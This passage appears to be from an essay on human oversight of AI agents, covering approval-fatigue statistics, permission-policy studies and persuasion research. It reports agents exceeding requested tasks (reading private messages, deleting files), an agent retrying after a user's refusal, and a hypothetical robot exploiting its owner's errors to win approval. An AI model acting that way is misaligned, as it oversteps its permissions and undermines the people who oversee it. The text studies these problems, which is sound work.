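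That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic ran a more informative test using commands known to be dangerous, according to a blog post by Hyrax. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The test needs independent repetition, because this account is second-hand and the company used the test to justify changing its own product.

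If the robot's owner were this inattentive, approving every good plan but stopping only 13.6% of bad ones, her off switch would be nearly useless. Asking her would be worth 2.27 points, compared with 2 points for acting without asking.

An agent's requests for approval are often hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

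*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways for an AI assistant to ask for permission. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The assistant asked one group about every action and a second group only about actions that a model had flagged. People in the third group first set their own rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action. The table shows how often people approved the extra actions when the assistant asked.

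| Action nobody had requested | Every action | Flagged actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They blocked only 40% of the extra actions, counting those their rules had forbidden, while the group that had to approve each action blocked 60%. Yan can't say why, because the study compared whole designs. The study also had no real stakes, and some people may have welcomed the call to the airport. Still, the results suggest that people aren't necessarily safer when they write the rules themselves.

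An AI agent may respond to a refusal by trying another approach, which can leave the user unsure whether it is still respecting their limit. This happened to one person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who had refused several of the agent's requests.

People may review an agent's work better when they have fewer, larger things to judge. Hyrax reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users may reject many plans for being clumsy rather than dangerous, but they are at least reading them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a similar pattern among experienced users, who approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

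### Reliance and persuasion

Making AI easier to work with can also make people rely on it when they shouldn't. *Trusting the Tool* mentions research in which people who received fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. Companies also profit from removing interruptions. Anthropic says business customers who use its automatic approvals complete about 25% more code changes.

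Knowledge of how people respond to machines is also useful for persuading or deceiving people. Critch has seen research on human-robot interaction that aimed to deceive people, and he warns that such work can weaken norms of honesty across society. He still recommends the field, partly because he doesn't expect his readers to do that kind of work. That reason offers little reassurance once the methods are public, because other people can use them.

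One way to distinguish helpful research from persuasion is to measure people's responses to right and wrong advice separately. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, when sources seemed supportive, people accepted right advice more often (77% instead of 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35% instead of 92%). A design that improved both figures would help people judge advice, whereas one that only increased acceptance would make the system more persuasive. A company could easily mistake greater persuasiveness for success because its customers would look more satisfied.

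Companies will probably make their products pleasant to use without outside help. They have less reason to plant dangerous requests among ordinary ones and publish how many their customers miss, so independent researchers could add more by running such tests.

### When people can't check the work

As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the fake hotel review task, where the AI did better alone than with a person involved. Asking people to approve every answer will therefore protect them less.

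Some work will remain easy to check even when it is hard to do. For example, a person who couldn't find the shortest route through 50 towns can still confirm that a proposed route visits them all and add up its length. But she can't tell whether a shorter route exists, and many important questions, such as the long-term effects of an economic policy, have no quick check.

AI can help people check commands for danger. If a classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands, a person misses 86%, and their errors are independent, then 9.5% get past both. The person adds little by reviewing the same commands, but could be more useful testing the classifier on commands whose effects are already known. These tests can only include dangers that somebody has thought of, so a classifier that passes them may still miss new ones.

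People also know things about their own wishes that experts can't work out for them. The robot's owner may know nothing about robotics and still know that she wants to keep her grandmother's letters. That knowledge stops helping when she can't tell what a plan would do. If her answers are no better than a coin toss, asking her is worth 1 point and acting without asking is worth 2, so a robot that shares her goals should stop asking. A robot that doesn't share her goals could make the same calculation and look just as reasonable, and it could use what it knows about her mistakes to get a plan approved. Research on interaction can improve the owner's judgement, but it doesn't give the robot good aims.

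A robot's owner who can't judge its plan can still limit the damage by insisting on a version she can undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether an action is reversible. For example, the robot could put her papers in a box for a year instead of throwing them out, so she wouldn't have to know today which ones she will need.
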